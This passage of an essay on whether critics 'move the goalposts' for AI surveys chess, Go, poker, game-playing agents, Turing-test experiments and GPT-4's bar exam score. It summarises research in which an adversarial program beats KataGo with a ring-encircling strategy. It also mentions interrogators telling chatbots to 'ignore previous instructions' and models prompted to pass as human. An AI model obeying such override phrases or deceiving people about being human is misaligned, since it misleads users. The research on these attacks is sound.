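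He asks readers to suppose that a grandmaster plays well mostly by comparing the position with 10,000 others. We would call this insight, because the right comparison "just occurs" to the player. If a computer did the same thing, we could watch it go through the list and would conclude that it had no insight. We mostly don't know what our own brains are doing, so the fact that chess doesn't *feel* like a search is weak evidence about how people play it.

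McDermott counts Deep Blue's narrowness against it. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won. He concludes that it is "a little bit" intelligent, and says that denying it really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. McDermott likens thinking to flying, so he counts a machine that gets the result as thinking, whatever its method. Hofstadter likens it to flapping, which is only one way to get the result. No chess game could settle which of them is right, because they agree about what the machine did. They also agree that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence, so their disagreement is partly about what to call a narrow success.

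Simon and the philosopher John Searle disagreed more sharply. Simon told the same reporter that he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because it didn't need to consider every possible move but recognised and discarded useless possibilities, as people do. Searle replied that chess is mathematically trivial, since both players can see everything and every position has an optimal move. He considered a machine that wins at chess no more important than a pocket calculator, and said human intelligence requires consciousness.

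Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, so he wasn't moving the goalposts. But someone who holds this view can't learn much from any game. They could have dismissed the result just as easily if Deep Blue had also explained its moves and written a good book about the match. Searle also said that chess is "not like football or war" because both players can see everything, and this point does suggest what a harder game would be like.

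Simon's claim about selectivity conflicts with the account of John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) says that early programs picked out promising moves and ignored the rest, but that programmers gave this up around 1969 and relied on computing power to examine every move. Both men have a point, because alpha-beta pruning does discard moves, but only those it has proved can't matter. A human player discards moves that merely look bad, which is riskier but saves far more work. McCarthy notes that Deep Blue also did some of this riskier pruning deep in its search.

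McCarthy criticized the research rather than the machine. He liked to quote the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly used in genetics. McCarthy (1989) suggests that Kronrod may have been defending himself against physicists who resented his using their computer time for a chess match. But McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

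McCarthy argued that competition between chess programs had led researchers to neglect how people analyse a position. People split it into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each part before considering how they interact. Chess programs treated the board as a whole and used computing power to make up for the inefficiency. McCarthy proposed a thought experiment, "wide chess", played on a board of 8 by 32 squares. People would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, but programs of the existing kind would no longer be able to search deeply.

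Of all these responses, McCarthy's is the most useful, because he also said what would impress him. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, where better ideas would have to replace faster hardware. DeepMind's AlphaZero later went some way towards this. In 2017 it learned chess by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. (It did much more arithmetic on each position, though, so it would not have met a strict limit on computing.)

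Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, also discounted the win, saying that there was "no psychology at work" in the machine, according to *Deep Blue and human intelligence*. Other people discounted it because the machine was narrow. They could test that objection by asking the machine to do anything else, and a broader machine would have answered it. The objection that "it only searches" was much weaker unless the speaker could say what else would have been needed.

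### Why Go came next

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped design Deep Blue, later recalled that many people accused his team of tailoring its methods to one narrow problem. These critics pointed to Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In the summer of 1997 David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless" for the game and that a program would have to "play smart like a person". The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer".

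People had named Go before machines beat the best human players at chess, so the timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that Go was a moved goalpost. Dreyfus had put Go in the same class as chess in 1965. After Kasparov's victory in 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested either Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

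They also had technical reasons for expecting it to be harder:

- **There are too many moves.** McCarthy put the number at about 40 in a chess position but up to 361 in Go. Take 250 as a typical figure for Go. The twelve-move search that took Deep Blue seven seconds in the best case would then take about four weeks, even with perfect pruning.
- **Positions are hard to score.** Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess. In Go, all the stones are alike, and whether a group is worth anything may depend on a fight that has yet to start on the other side of the board.
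- **The board has to be divided up.** McCarthy thought that splitting the position into parts was "absolutely necessary for Go", and nobody knew how to make computers do it well.

In August 1998 Fotland's Go program lost a game despite a handicap of 29 stones, an enormous head start. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* presents the game as a severe test of a top program.

The experts disagreed about what success at Go would show. Fotland expected that writing a strong Go program would "teach us more about making computers think like people" than chess had, according to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002). The chess news site ChessBase replied in *Forget chess* that Go might indeed lead to breakthroughs in simulating intuition, but that a "number-crunching brute force solution" would probably come first, as it had in chess. This disagreement was useful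 to have in advance because it concerned how a machine would win, not only whether it would.

Others wanted to change the task as well as the game. Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College, pointed out in 1999 that programs already matched the best people at many board games, but people also learn, plan, allocate resources and combine several kinds of knowledge. She based her new challenges for researchers on those differences. By 2014, Go was the one classic game in which "wetware still dominates hardware", in the words of Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014).

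### AlphaGo and move 37

The first big improvement came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. The program samples lines of play instead of examining every move, and judges a move by how often the sampled games end well. Plaat, who had worked on game programs for years, describes how strange this seemed to people brought up on minimax, because it skips moves by design. The method worked much better, but programs then stalled at around strong amateur level.

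AlphaGo, built by Google-owned DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. DeepMind trained a policy network on records of strong players' games until it could often predict the next move. It then improved a copy of the network through self-play and used the resulting games to train a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

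In simplified form, the search gives each possible move a score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines tried so far that begin with this move, and P is the probability the policy network gives the move. N is the number of lines tried from the position, n is the number of those that began with this move, and c is a constant. The program follows the move with the highest score, reaches a new position, evaluates it and updates the averages. At first P matters most, so the search concentrates on moves a strong player might consider. As n grows, the second term shrinks relative to Q, and the score depends more on the results. After trying many thousands of lines, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

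In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, nineteen years after Hut had estimated that it would take a hundred. Plaat writes that experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

People remember the match mostly for move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players thought gave away too much territory that early in a game. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. David Silver, who led the project, said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about one in ten thousand.

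The formula helps to explain how this could happen. Because P was so small, the search would have been unlikely to try the move at first, but the lines that began with it must have gone well enough to raise Q and lead to more tries. So the program did not just copy its human examples. Unlike the move that worried Kasparov, Move 37 came from the search working as intended, and professionals came to admire it. That is decent evidence of originality at Go. Whether to call it creativity depends on whether the word requires more than a new and good idea.

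Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move, after which AlphaGo played badly. Human players soon began to study AlphaGo's games for ideas. In October 2017, DeepMind announced a version that had learned through self-play alone. Neither of the earlier predictions was quite right. AlphaGo didn't win by brute force, but it didn't learn like a person either, since no one could play millions of practice games. McCarthy's claim about dividing up the board also seemed wrong, since nobody had programmed AlphaGo to do this, though its networks may have learned something similar.

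People could still discount the result because AlphaGo could only play Go. This objection was sound and predated AlphaGo, since McDermott had said the same about Deep Blue in 1997. Chollet's point that developers can buy skill with unlimited data also applies, because self-play produces as much data as they can pay for. But AlphaGo still deserved more weight than Deep Blue. People had named Go because it seemed to need learned pattern recognition rather than calculation, and AlphaGo did have learned pattern recognition. AlphaZero then used much the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which showed a little breadth, though only among board games.

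### Poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Poker avoids Searle's complaint about chess, that the players can see everything. The right bet depends on hidden cards and on what the opponent will infer from the bet, so a program can't simply search forward from a known position. Bluffing also looks like psychology. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had worked out much of its strategy by playing against itself and gradually adjusting its choices until they were hard to exploit.

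This strategy has to include some bluffing, because a player who bets only on good hands gives them away. That is true whether or not anyone is trying to read a face. As with chess, the machine's play showed that people had misunderstood part of the game, so there was good reason to treat bluffing as weaker evidence of insight afterwards.

Researchers chose StarCraft II, a computer war game, because players act in real time, see only part of the map and must plan far ahead. In early 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. Players objected that it could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera, and that in important fights it gave commands faster and more precisely than a human could.

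These objections were good scientific criticism because they identified an advantage that had nothing to do with strategy, and they would have been just as valid if AlphaStar had lost. DeepMind responded by giving the program a camera view and tighter limits on its speed. Later that year, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's public server.

Dota 2 added teamwork, since each side has five players controlling characters with different abilities. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five cooperating programs, beat the reigning world champions 2–0, although the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. That restriction was another fair reason for caution, and anyone could have stated it beforehand. When OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, it won over 99% of more than 7,000 games, but a few groups worked out how to beat it repeatedly.

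### Beating strong Go programs with odd strategies

After 2017, people routinely described the best Go programs as superhuman. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program did not play Go well in general, but it beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

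The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones, although a competent amateur would see it coming. The strategy also worked against other leading programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, without help from a computer during play.

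KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

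These losses are a reason to give the earlier victories less weight, whether or not anyone wanted the machines to fail. A Go program that understood when a group of stones is in danger should not lose this way nearly every time. The programs still beat people who are trying to play good Go, which is what "superhuman" had meant. But the word had also implied that they understood the game better than people do in every respect, and the new results are strong evidence against that.

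A professional might also lose to an unfamiliar trick, but would probably work out what had happened after a game or two. A program with fixed weights keeps losing to it until somebody retrains it. Davis meant something close to this in 1996 when he praised Kasparov for stepping outside the game to find the machine's weakness. If he had predicted that people would still be able to do this to a program far stronger than any human player, his claim about abstraction could have been proved wrong, and the Go results would now be good evidence for it.

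## Conversation, exams and other tests of language

People could dismiss Deep Blue and AlphaGo because each played only one game. A machine that converses well is harder to dismiss this way, because the person talking to it can bring up chess, arithmetic, poetry or the weather. Turing chose typed questions and answers partly because they could cover so many subjects.

### The imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game played by three people. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place. Most researchers now use a simpler version, in which a person and a machine each try to convince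 the interrogator that they are the human.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also expected "the use of words and general educated opinion" to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

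In the first forecast, Turing was only predicting how far programmers would get by 2000, but many people have read it as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. The standard in his original question is that the machine has to fool people as often as a man would.

Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and offered the imitation game as a replacement, so he wasn't claiming that a pass would prove a machine had some hidden thing called thought. He also granted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would play badly, which means that a failure doesn't prove much either.

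But Turing clearly believed that a pass should impress people, and he argued this by comparison with the oral examination, or *viva voce*, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that had written a sonnet and could explain why "a spring day" would not do in place of "a summer's day" (it wouldn't scan). He doubted that even his critic Jefferson would call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it kept answering like that. This argument depends on sustained follow-up questions, and there isn't time for many of them in five minutes.

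Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, goes further and says that Turing was describing how people come to *judge* that something is intelligent, not proposing a test of intelligence. On this reading, the verdict depends partly on who is judging, as it does in a cooking contest. This fits the second forecast well, since that forecast is about what people would say. It fits the *viva voce* passage less well, because examiners are trying to find out something about the student.

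Turing described an earlier version of the game in a 1948 report, with chess instead of conversation. A weak player faces either another weak player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator follows by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had tried a version of this. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) argue in *Turing's First Imitation Game* that such a result could mean either that the machine is playing like a person or that a weak player, concentrating on a game with strict rules, is playing like a machine. A short typed chat between strangers raises the same worry, because a machine doesn't need much intelligence to match people if the conditions stop them from showing much.

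### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Philosophers had doubts about the imitation game long before any machine did well at it. In 1964 Keith Gunderson imagined a contest in which you put your foot through a hole in a wall and guess whether a person has stepped on it or a device has dropped a rock on it. If you can't tell, that doesn't show that the device can do what people do.

Two years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed, applied a template and swapped the pronouns, so that "my" became "your". A mention of the user's mother might prompt it to ask about the family. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or went back to something the user had said earlier. The role suited the program because a therapist can answer a question with another question and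 doesn't have to know anything about the world.

Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Reactions like hers alarmed Weizenbaum and became known as the ELIZA effect. He also described the discounting step of the proxy cycle, writing that once someone explains how such a program works, its magic crumbles away.

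Rapaport gives the example of a user who pretended to be Hamlet while talking to ELIZA. Towards the end, the program repeated one of his earlier remarks, which by chance fitted the new context so well that he replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" He had learned something about the play, though ELIZA had contributed no insight.

By the late 1960s there was good evidence that people can see understanding where there is very little. Anyone who cites this evidence to question a machine's later success on a language test isn't inventing an excuse after the fact.

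The first widely reported "pass" came in June 2014, at a University of Reading event at the Royal Society in London. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats that it was human. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Within days, critics objected that the organisers had used Turing's forecast as a pass mark. The persona also gave the program an excuse for poor English and for not knowing things. It told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that a camel might have three legs.

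Both objections were sound, and they would have applied equally to a program that fooled only two judges. Later experiments have made the first objection look even stronger.

### A missed deadline

By 2000, the end of the fifty years Turing had allowed, no machine had met his forecast. In *Look who's moving the goal posts now* (2001), the philosopher Larry Hauser used this to turn the charge of moving the goalposts back on those who made it. He replied to worries that the imitation game was too easy by arguing that the "abject failure" of Turing's first prediction showed otherwise, and confirmed the game as an apt test of human-level intelligence. He thought the failure also counted against hopes of building such intelligence any time soon.

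By then some AI researchers also wanted to drop the test. "Turing Test Considered Harmful", a 1995 paper by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, had urged the field to stop treating the game as its goal. Hayes and Ford had reasons that didn't depend on how well machines had done, including the unreliability of human judges. But in general, researchers who give up a target after missing it for decades look no better than critics who move one after machines have hit it.

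If you accepted Hauser's argument in 2001 that the machines' failure was evidence of a good test, you have to give a later pass some weight. But the failure showed that the game was hard for the machines of the time, and a test can be hard without measuring intelligence. No computer in 2000 could have won a beauty contest either, and Turing designed his game specifically so that physical appearance would not count.

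Hauser also thought that Turing's second forecast had come true in practice, because people commonly acknowledged that computers think. He took this as ample confirmation that they do think in some manner. That seems too quick, because people also say that a car doesn't want to start, and Turing himself thought it absurd to settle the question by surveying how people use the words.

### The three-party experiment

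In 2025 Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released the results of a much more careful test. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), also includes a longer follow-up.

In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an interrogator talked to a single witness and judged whether it was human. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. In the new three-party experiment, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at once, knowing that exactly one of them was human, and had to choose which. This is usually harder for the machine than the earlier game, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person. In other three-party tests, interrogators had correctly identified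 older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, and a typical conversation was eight messages long. Every language model received a short prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with useful background such as recent news. In some games the prompt also included instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

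The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

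Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person. But interrogators who guessed at random would give every machine a 50% score. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators usually identified it as a machine, so they can't all have been guessing.

The 73% for GPT-4.5 is odd in a different way, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. People could tell GPT-4.5 from a human, but they usually got the labels the wrong way round. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators comparing each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like. A machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to play a slang-using 19-year-old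 too.

Ordinary interrogators still couldn't reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a person when a follow-up extended the test from five minutes to 15. In that study, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, each lasting a full 15 minutes. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The same team ran both studies with the same persona, so it would be good to see other researchers repeat the work.

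These figures also show why 30% was a bad pass mark for Goostman. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored 27% with the Prolific group. And both new models beat 30% overall even without the persona, so Turing's first forecast had come true by 2025, a quarter of a century late. He was also too optimistic about the hardware. He expected a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to be enough, while LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times as much. (The experiment doesn't show that a model has to be this large to pass.)

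Turing's example questions were about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position, but in the experiment 61% of games included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators most often mentioned writing style when explaining their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human.

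In 1950 people might have expected a machine to give itself away by failing to understand a poem. By 2025 they expected a machine to know about poetry, so they looked for other signs, such as typos and personality. Something like the proxy cycle had happened within the test, even though the test was still a conversation. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare, because the interrogators are part of the measuring instrument and their expectations change.

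### Does the pass count?

Those who think it does can point out that the test had been public for 75 years, so what counted as success was settled in advance. It lets a sceptic ask anything, and machines failed it for decades. Jones and Bergen also argue that the persona prompt isn't cheating, since every computer program, including ELIZA, needs instructions. Turing would probably have agreed, since he expected programmers to build in deliberate mistakes. Some philosophers now cite the result as part of a broader case that current AI has human-level intelligence.

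But the persona makes it hard to treat the score as a measure of intelligence. Telling GPT-4.5 which manner to adopt doubled its rate from 36% to 73%, though its knowledge and ability to reason were the same in both conditions. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Figuring that out seems to need more intelligence than following the instructions does, and the researchers had done most of it for the model.

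Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. This doesn't seem to follow. If an interrogator decides mostly on style, the person and the machine are competing on style, and including a real person only makes that contest harder.

A second group accepts that machines have passed but thinks passing never mattered. The philosopher Ned Block gave one of the best arguments for this in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a limited length. It would pass just by looking up replies, so the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote them. Searle's argument about programs and understanding leads to a similar conclusion. Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations,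 so the example shows only that passing without intelligence is conceivable. How strongly a real pass suggests intelligence depends on how *likely* a machine is to pass without it. The findings about style and persona help more with that question, because they describe what influenced the verdicts.

Bergen himself now says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Although he said this after the result, people could check his reason against the transcripts. It would also apply if the machines had lost, since a machine that failed for being too formal or knowing too much would not have shown that it was stupid.

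Rapaport considers the pass irrelevant for a more practical reason. Most people who use language models take the answers at face value rather than testing them. When he searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, the AI-written summary combined the actor with a professor of the same name. Someone who believed it would be equally misled whether or not the system could pass as human in a chat. He is right about the danger, but his argument is about when to trust machines, not how much evidence of intelligence a pass provides.

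The third response is that machines haven't properly passed the Turing test. Rapaport also gives the best defence of this view. He says there is no single Turing test, only many similar ones, and he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Language models do well with what Rapaport calls credulous judges, ordinary people having an ordinary chat. He says they have not generally convinced incredulous judges, who are experts on intelligence and who look for particular abilities and notice when they are missing.

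Turing wanted ordinary judges, and in 1952 he said the jury "should not be expert about machines". Demanding experts now changes his terms, though perhaps for the better. The experiment gives some reason to think tougher questioning would help, because the most accurate interrogators were those who typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. But Jones and Bergen warn that these people may simply have been better at the game, and neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. They haven't tried specialist interrogators, cash rewards, practice with feedback or conversations lasting hours. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's 2002 bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029 did specify interviews of about two hours.

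If an objector predicts that AI researchers will catch a machine nine times out of ten after questioning it for two hours, a test could prove the objector wrong. Rapaport's standard is much less definite. He lists 18 requirements for human intelligence, including making plans, caring about truth and learning from experience, but adds that the list isn't exhaustive, that a system need not meet every item, and that models may already do some of what he says they can't. He claims there is no evidence that language models can make their own plans to carry out, which seems inconsistent with METR's study, where AI agents wrote working code changes in response to problem reports. The list works well as a set of research goals, which is what he calls it, but nobody could use it to decide whether a machine had passed.

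Machines seem to have passed the test as most people understood it, but this seems to be fairly weak evidence of general intelligence. The remaining doubt about whether they would pass with expert interrogators is a reason to run the experiment with experts, and anyone who expects the machines to lose should want to see it done.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Professional exams seem to avoid the problem of gullible judges, because they have an official marking scheme. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that lawyers in the United States must pass to qualify. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. Newspapers widely repeated the top 10% figure.

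Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, re-examined the claim in a paper published in 2024. He found that the "top 10%" seemed to come from a comparison with people who had taken the exam in Illinois in February. Most people take it in July, and many of those who sit it in February have already failed once, so they tend to score lower. He then estimated where the same GPT-4 score would fall in other groups:

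| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers (the original claim) | about 90th | not given |
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez was correcting a number. He didn't need any view about whether machines can think, and the mistake would also have been worth correcting if it had made GPT-4 look worse than it was. He also questioned the marking of the essays, which hadn't followed the official procedure. But by his figures, GPT-4 still passes comfortably, with an overall score close to that of a typical person who qualifies. Someone who was impressed that a machine could pass the bar at all has little reason to change their mind.

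The other objection is that the exam doesn't test the same thing in a machine as it does in a person. Candidates spend months memorising rules from many areas of law, then apply them to invented cases under time pressure. A person who can do this has probably also learned to read carefully and to reason about unfamiliar disputes. A language model has processed a great deal of legal text, so recalling the rules may be the easy part for it. Soon after the announcement, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the related point that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

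The objection about recall is a dispute about the proxy, and recalculating percentiles could not settle it. It would apply even if every question had been new, so it differs from the suspicion that GPT-4 had seen the actual questions during training. OpenAI checked for that and reported that it made little difference to the results.

GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 probably wasn't all memory. GPT-3.5 had also processed a great deal of law, and it failed badly. GPT-4 may have remembered more, but the questions ask candidates to apply the rules as well as state them. Its weaker results on the essays fit the idea that it relied heavily on recall, but that evidence is shaky, given the doubts about the marking.

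Sceptics who discounted the result weren't obviously moving their own goalposts, because few of them had ever named the bar exam as the mark of a thinking machine. OpenAI had chosen it, along with many other exams that people find familiar. (Some researchers had named a language test of their own, the Winograd Schema Challenge, partly to avoid the trickery that the imitation game encourages.)

An examiner could investigate the recall objection with Turing's *viva voce*, asking GPT-4 why it gave an answer and then repeatedly changing the facts of the case. But Rapaport warns against taking a model's explanations at face value. When the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation, it replied that the subject's first name, Vera, was a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that this was the real reason and not just more plausible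 text, and Fortnow admitted some circularity. Rapaport adds that people also make up reasons for what they have done.

An examiner can test whether a model is only reciting without knowing its real reasons. The examiner can change a small fact in a standard case so that the correct verdict reverses. A student or machine that had memorised the case would tend to miss the reversal. The result could be evidence for or against recitation, as long as the examiner writes down the correct answers before asking.

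## When changing the test is scientific correction

People often find out that a test was a poor one only after a machine has passed it. They then have to change it late or go on using a bad test. To count as scientific correction, a late change needs a reason that people would have accepted whatever the result. Nobody can observe that directly, but there are three things to look for:

1. The reason doesn't depend on the machine having passed. Ideally someone gave it beforehand, or the critic already applies it to other tests.
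2. The new test could go against the critic, who predicts what the machine will get wrong and admits that a pass would count.
3. The new standard applies to people too, and to machines' earlier failures. If most people would fall short of it, or if it makes the old failures as doubtful as the new success, the critic has to say so.

### Popper and Lakatos

The demand for a prediction comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that scientists may add an assumption to save a theory from an awkward result only if it doesn't make the theory harder to test. Otherwise the addition is ad hoc. Someone who believes that all swans are white might explain a black one by saying that somebody painted it, which is easy to check. If they say instead that no black bird is a real swan, no black bird can prove them wrong.

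Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, preferred to judge a series of changes as a whole. Scientists in a *progressive* research programme respond to trouble with changes that predict something new, and at least some of those predictions come true. In a *degenerating* programme, they keep adjusting the theory to fit what has already happened.

A 2026 essay, *Summits and Goalposts*, applies this distinction to AI tests. Its example of good practice is the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found it. Astronomers later used the same reasoning for Mercury and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist, but the guess was still respectable because they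 could check it by looking. The essay's example of bad practice is the Ptolemaic astronomers who, in the traditional story, kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to fit each new observation.

On this view, critics act like Neptune's discoverers when they respond to a machine's success by explaining what was missing and building a test for it, as ARC's designers have done with their puzzles. Critics who only add reasons why the success doesn't count are acting like the astronomers who kept adding circles to their models of planetary motion to fit the observations.

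This distinction is useful but a little too lenient, because Lakatos also wanted some of the predictions to come true. Suppose a critic builds five careful tests, predicts each time that a machine without real understanding will fail, and sees machines pass all five. The critic has behaved well and may have taught everyone a lot about testing. But the claim that the machines lack understanding has led to five false predictions, so the critic should be less sure of it than at the start.

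Lakatos also described a way of protecting a claim by redefining its terms, which he called monster-barring. In *Proofs and Refutations*, a teacher and some pupils discuss a theorem about solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2

For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a definition of "polyhedron" that excludes it. He offers more definitions as more counterexamples turn up.

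The teacher goes back to the proof instead. One step assumes that if you cut out one face, you can stretch the rest of the surface flat. That doesn't work for the hollow cube, so the teacher writes the condition into the theorem. The theorem now covers fewer solids, just as it did after the pupil's redefinition, but everyone knows why and can work out whether it applies to the next odd solid.

Saying "that isn't *real* reasoning" after each success is monster-barring. To do what the teacher did, a critic would have to return to the original argument for the proxy and find the step that the machine's success disproved. For chess, that step was the assumption that no person or machine could play that well without general ability.

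### Standards that nobody had put into words

A critic may honestly be unable to give the reason in advance, because people often rely on a standard without knowing it. *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a graduate seminar about friendship with chatbots. If two people can be friends entirely through text, it seems a chatbot could be a friend too. A student who had made friends online replied that the comparison had brought out something they hadn't realised was important. They had always assumed, as nobody can with a chatbot, that two friends would meet if one travelled near the other. It would hurt if a friend came to a nearby town and didn't get in touch.

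The student put this into words only after chatbots had come close to meeting the usual description of an online friend, but it doesn't seem to be an excuse, because anyone could have asked people before chatbots existed what would hurt them. If people really held a standard, it should show in how they treated earlier cases. It should also hold when applied to people. Two pen-friends who are both too ill to travel can't expect to meet, and most of us would still call them friends. So the student has probably found one part of friendship, not a requirement for it.

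The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker gave a more general defence of late tests in June 2022, in an exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had been collecting silly mistakes by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Pinker asked whether they would be moving the goalposts if they kept finding new mistakes in newer models.

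Pinker thought this depended on what the mistakes were supposed to show. One question is the scientific one of whether people produce language the way GPT-3 does. For that purpose, Marcus and Davis were running experiments, and "it doesn't make sense in science to set up a single benchmark" for good, because people need more sensitive instruments as they learn more. As further evidence, Pinker noted that GPT-3's training text came to half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years.

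The other question is whether engineers can reach humanlike AI by making such models bigger. Pinker doubted that bigger models would avoid the blunders. He added that even if they did, this wouldn't show that they were approaching artificial general intelligence, because he considers the idea of general intelligence meaningless.

Aaronson didn't answer the point about new tests directly. He thought the real disagreement was over whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, and gave an example of something almost anyone would call superintelligent, a simulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing world politics, and that without a criterion nobody can say what counts as intelligent.

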